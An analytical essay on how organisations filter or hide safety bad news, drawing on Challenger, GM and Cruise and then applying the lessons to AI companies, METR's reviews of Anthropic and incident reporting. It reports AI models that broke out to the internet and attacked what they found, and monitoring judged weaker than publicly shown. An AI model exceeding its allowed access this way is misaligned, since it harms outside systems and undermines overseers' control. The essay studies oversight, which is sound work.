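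The bureau may have disagreed honestly in the first few weeks. That is much harder to believe by June 1942, because the bureau could have settled the question of depth at any time with a fishing net. The same standard applies to AI. If the software company tells the hospital that its nurses are using the assistant wrongly, the hospital can ask how often the assistant fails when nurses follow the instructions exactly. If most nurses make the same mistake, the company has learned something about the assistant's design.

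### Getting used to warnings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found damage to such seals in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that they analysed the damage rather than hiding it, found a reason to accept it, and began to treat that amount of damage as normal. When a later flight had slightly worse damage, it looked like a small departure from normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", and stresses that managers were mostly following NASA's rules.

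One objection to Vaughan's account is that some people never got used to the damage. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Thiokol, warned in a July 1985 memo that a seal failure could cost lives. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the original advice. Vaughan answers that the rules did not require managers to pass on a concern they considered resolved, which would mean that NASA's own procedures filtered the warning.

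The meeting also shows how measurements can outweigh judgement. NASA's managers wanted numbers, and Boisjoly could say only that the cold was moving the seals "away from goodness". OpenAI's testers were in much the same position before the GPT-4o update. But data supporting Boisjoly's concern already existed. The commission later found that seals had been damaged on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that the seven flights with seal damage would include all four of the coldest. The pattern was hard to see because Thiokol's engineers had compared only the flights with damage.

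Part of the failure therefore came from poor statistics rather than habit. A reviewer new to the project might have noticed how far the standard had drifted, but would still have needed the data from every flight. Engineers can guard against drift by writing down, before a flight or an AI model's release, how much damage or how many alerts would make them stop.

### Lawyers, labels and share prices

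General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Its engineers classed the stalling as a "customer convenience" issue, so GM did not treat it as urgently as a safety defect. An inquiry GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas found that the engineers had not understood the link between the switch and the airbags. The label was an honest mistake at first, but it kept the problem from people who might have corrected it. GM recalled the cars only in 2014, about a decade after the first reports, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

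Lawyers also influenced what GM's staff wrote. A 2008 company presentation listed 69 words and phrases to avoid in safety documents, and suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". GM had a legitimate reason to discourage exaggeration, since a careless phrase can mislead a jury, but "defect" also had a legal meaning that could trigger a recall. Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. The inquiry treated this supposed rule as close to a company legend, so the belief may have suppressed evidence without anyone giving the order.

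AI companies also have to label events whose cause is open to dispute. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces criticism of the letter by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who notes that Anthropic later retreated from it. According to Zvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. A company that labels such an event a configuration error may never investigate why the models attacked.

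Pressure from launches and investors is harder to isolate, because it works through people's choice of words and labels. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found that American share prices reacted more strongly to companies' bad news than to their good news. They interpret this as a sign that managers release good news early and hold bad news back until it has built up. Fear of shareholder lawsuits can instead lead managers to announce bad news sooner. The study concerned financial news, so it offers only indirect evidence about safety reports.

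### The Cruise robotaxi

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to a blog post by Cruise, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled forward to get out of the way. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

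Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators, and publicly filed the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The report shows that Cruise's senior leaders learned what had happened within hours.

At first Cruise did not know about the dragging. Its response team classed the crash as minor and raised it to the highest level about an hour and 40 minutes later. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but the photographs did not reach the company's database until 2:23 am. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 am, but the system didn't notify anyone for more than four hours. Meanwhile, early news stories blamed the taxi for the whole accident, and senior staff concentrated on correcting them. At 12:53 am Cruise issued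 a statement that blamed the Nissan's driver and did not mention the dragging.

At 3:45 am, engineer Matt Wood told colleagues in the company's emergency chat that the taxi had moved forward after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the report, writes that senior leaders met at 6:45 am and decided not to give journalists the full video or change the statement. When safety and engineering staff asked that afternoon whether to take the fleet off the road, the chief executive and the chief operating officer said no.

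| Audience in October 2023 | What Cruise provided | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second video and a statement about the Nissan | The taxi's impact and the dragging |
| Mayor's office, federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, morning of 3 October | The full video, over a faulty internet connection | Any spoken mention of the dragging |
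| City transport, police and fire officials, that afternoon | The full video, over a good connection | Cruise did not raise the dragging, but officials saw it and asked |
| NHTSA, written report that afternoon | A description of the crash; Cruise also sent the full video separately | The dragging |
| NHTSA, ten-day report | An updated report | The dragging |

The plan for the meetings was to show the video, let it "speak for itself", and answer questions. That worked with the city officials, who could see it properly. The state regulators left without realising what had happened, and learned about the dragging from another agency. The omission of the dragging from the ten-day report looks more like filtering. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal checked for updates before filing the report, but nobody had said that the dragging belonged in it.

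On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to pedestrians and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere. Its chief executive and other senior executives resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and finally described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA.

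Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had tried to mislead them. Welch (2024) notes in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise paid for the inquiry, which is one reason for caution. The law firm also did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the state officials had seen. However, it had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and records, and NHTSA received the full video within hours, which Cruise would be unlikely to have sent if it planned to hide the dragging.

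Ten months later, Cruise entered an agreement accepting responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report of 3 October, on a form that specifically called for details of what happened after the crash. This admission and the law firm's conclusion are hard to reconcile. The law firm was judging what individuals had meant to do, mostly from their own recollections and messages, while the company was settling a criminal charge, which companies sometimes admit to in order to avoid a trial. The admission is therefore stronger evidence about the report than about any one person's motives.

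Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and agreed to three years of compliance measures. Prosecutors gave it credit for investigating itself and publishing the results. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. NHTSA also required a plan for better reporting, according to CarPro. With $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, the fines came to about $2.1 million, less than half a percent of the $478 million that GM's filings recorded as the cost of restructuring Cruise after the service stopped. Losing its permit and the regulators' trust did Cruise far more damage than the fines, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

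Leaders disclosed the dragging only partially. They knowingly withheld it from journalists, which is suppression. They gave regulators evidence of it but no explanation, and left it out of the document where the law required it. A rule that only requires a company to have "provided" the facts would miss most of this. A better form would require companies to state whether the vehicle moved after the first impact or, for an AI agent, whether it took any further action after the first violation.

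### When hiding is cheaper

A simple model shows when a company that cares only about money would report an incident. Suppose that reporting costs it $10 million for certain, in repairs, lawsuits and lost business. If it hides the incident and somebody finds out, it pays $40 million. It reports if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

| Case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
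|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of discovery | $10 million | $8 million | Hide |
| 30% chance of discovery | $10 million | $12 million | Report |
| 20% chance, with a safe harbour | $6 million | $8 million | Report |

Without a safe harbour, an organisation does better to report an incident than to conceal it once the chance of discovery passes 25%. Regulators can therefore encourage reporting if they look for more incidents, raise the penalty for concealment, or reduce what organisations lose by reporting honestly.

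The model applies only if decision-makers know about the incident. Suppose bad news has to pass through a team leader, a department head, a vice president and the chief executive's office, and each passes it on with probability 0.7. It reaches the top with probability 0.7^4, or about 24%. In the other 76% of cases, the decision-makers never face the choice, so a larger penalty cannot influence their decision.

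A larger penalty could make things worse. If it frightened people at each layer into passing on bad news only 60% of the time, just 13% would get through all four layers. Raising the rate at each layer to 90% would let 66% through, and removing two of the four layers would let 49% through. If the law punishes a company only for what its leaders knew, the leaders also have a reason to leave the layers as they are.

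Cruise doesn't fit either part of the model. The news reached its leaders in about nine hours, so the internal layers worked fairly well. Police officers, firefighters and bystanders had been at the scene, so discovery was almost certain and full disclosure was clearly less harmful to the company than concealment. The leaders seem to have been too preoccupied with the news coverage to compare the two. A person in the room whose job was to ask what the regulators still didn't know would have helped Cruise more than better incentives.

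### Who speaks up

The figure of 30% of bad news lost per layer is invented, but people do hold bad news back. In experiments published in 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news, even when they were not to blame for it. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, mostly in professional and management jobs, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important problem with a superior. Many feared that people would see them as troublemakers. The sample is too small to estimate the rate in other workplaces.

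Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer medication errors. In a 1996 study of eight units at two hospitals, she found that the better-led units had more recorded errors. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units. An observer who did not know these rates ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the rates. Edmondson concluded that the better units were more willing to report errors. With only eight units, the study cannot rule out that some of them also made more errors, but it is a good reason not to reward a department for reporting few errors.

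Edmondson later called the difference psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit a mistake or question a decision without being humiliated or punished. Randomised trials have since tested whether leaders can create it. In a 2014 trial, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues assigned 55 medical students to assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking. When the surgeon made a mistake, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the others. But in a 2016 trial, Raemer and colleagues gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up and found no significant improvement in a later simulation. In a much larger trial at a healthcare company, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe asked managers to hold regular individual meetings with staff, and employees' ratings of psychological safety rose.

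The first two trials suggest that a leader's behaviour in the room matters more than a course. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, where an engineer may own shares whose value depends on the launch. A student who corrects a surgeon also gets an answer within seconds, while an engineer's warning has to get through several meetings. Higher survey ratings do not show that more warnings reached anyone who could act on them.

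An AI company could run its own trial cheaply by having the chair open a randomly chosen half of its launch reviews by asking everyone for the best reason to delay. It would then count the concerns raised in each group and, more importantly, how many led to a confirmed fault. If the reviews that opened with the question raised twice as many concerns but found no more faults, the question would have increased discussion without improving safety.

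### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies also choose what to show the public about their own safety. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the internal version for METR. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

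The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore agree with its conclusion but have too much confidence in one of the safeguards.

Someone at Anthropic decided to leave the examples out, so this was not filtering. It was not simple suppression either, because the company gave the examples to outside reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or delete parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it deleted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own document, so it could not reveal anything that had not reached the people who wrote that document.

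Counting the failures in the internal and public versions of a report could show whether a company's omissions favour it. Suppose the internal version has 20 examples of monitoring, eight of them failures, and the public version keeps ten examples, of which one is a failure. If the company had chosen the ten without regard to the results, it would have kept so few failures only about 1% of the time. That would be strong evidence that failures were more likely to be left out, but not that the company had a bad motive, since describing a failed monitor may help someone evade it. The company could address that risk by publishing the total number of failures and withholding the details.

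METR's next assessment had a larger gap. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using the evidence to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could increase the risks METR worries about. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The argument about risk is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost anything about how a company builds its models.

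METR limited the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had agreed in advance that it could reveal whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended on the missing evidence. Reviewers could also state whether the missing evidence would make a reader more or less worried. This would give away few secrets, and it made the October review of the monitoring useful.

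The same work produced an open disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. A company that changes a threshold as its models approach it may have learned that the old one was flawed, or may want to avoid the consequences of crossing it. Outsiders can better judge which reason applies if the company also publishes how its models would have scored against the old threshold.

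### Countermeasures and their side effects

Heavier penalties for late reports discourage companies from hiding incidents, but badly designed ones also discourage them from reporting after a deadline has passed. If a company pays as much for reporting on day 20 as for never reporting, it has no reason to come forward once it has missed a 15-day deadline. The penalty should therefore rise with the delay but always stay well below the penalty for concealment. It should also fall on the company and not on the engineer who sent the report, or the engineer may pretend not to have noticed the incident. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, objects more broadly that people determined to get around a rule will find a way, so rules achieve little in a company whose staff don't share their purpose. The Cruise case partly supports this, because the company could argue that it had disclosed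 everything by sending the video. But it was fined under a rule specific enough to make that argument fail.

Rewards can bring out information that penalties don't. Under some American laws, people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of large corporate frauds in health care, where such rewards are common, and 14% in industries where they are not. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may explain only part of the gap. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines. An employee who expects a share of the penalty may wait for the problem to grow, or go to the regulator before the company has a chance to fix it. Reducing the reward for employees who delay reporting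 would help. Small rewards for every near-miss report would mostly produce trivial reports, while bonuses for low incident counts reward people for not reporting.

Reviewers who depend on a company for their next invitation have a reason to be gentle, as METR's investigators admitted after the Hugging Face inquiry. The best evidence for removing that incentive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned factories either to the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, or to a new one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The trial tested these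 changes together, so it doesn't show how much rotating auditors would achieve alone. Measuring chimney smoke is also more standardised than assessing a frontier model. AI reviewers who change every year would spend much of that year learning how the company works, so replacing half of a team at a time might be better.

Direct access to the board skips most of the layers. In the model, a warning that needs only one person to pass it on gets through 70% of the time instead of 24%. But directors meet rarely and may not be able to tell a serious technical warning from a minor one, so they need someone to sort the reports, who then becomes another layer. That person should work for the board and give it a list of everything set aside. Managers may also treat any use of the channel as disloyal. Companies can reduce this problem by having certain staff, such as the head of testing, report to the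 board every quarter whether or not anything is wrong.

Outside detection is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on anyone inside the company speaking up. In the model, it raises the chance of discovery, and leaders also learn from it about incidents that their own staff failed to pass on. Even a request from outside can have this effect. Anthropic found its fourth break-in, which its first search had missed, while compiling transcripts for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It provides much better evidence than the first search, although a Claude model was again judging the behaviour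 of Claude models.

The drawback is that more outsiders see private conversations and trade secrets. A regulator could avoid much of this by having the company run a search that outsiders design. The outsiders would plant a few known incidents among the transcripts to measure how many the search misses. Regulators can also compare notes with little effort. In the Cruise case, state officials left their meeting on 3 October without knowing about the dragging. A few hours later, that afternoon, city officials watched the full video and asked about it.
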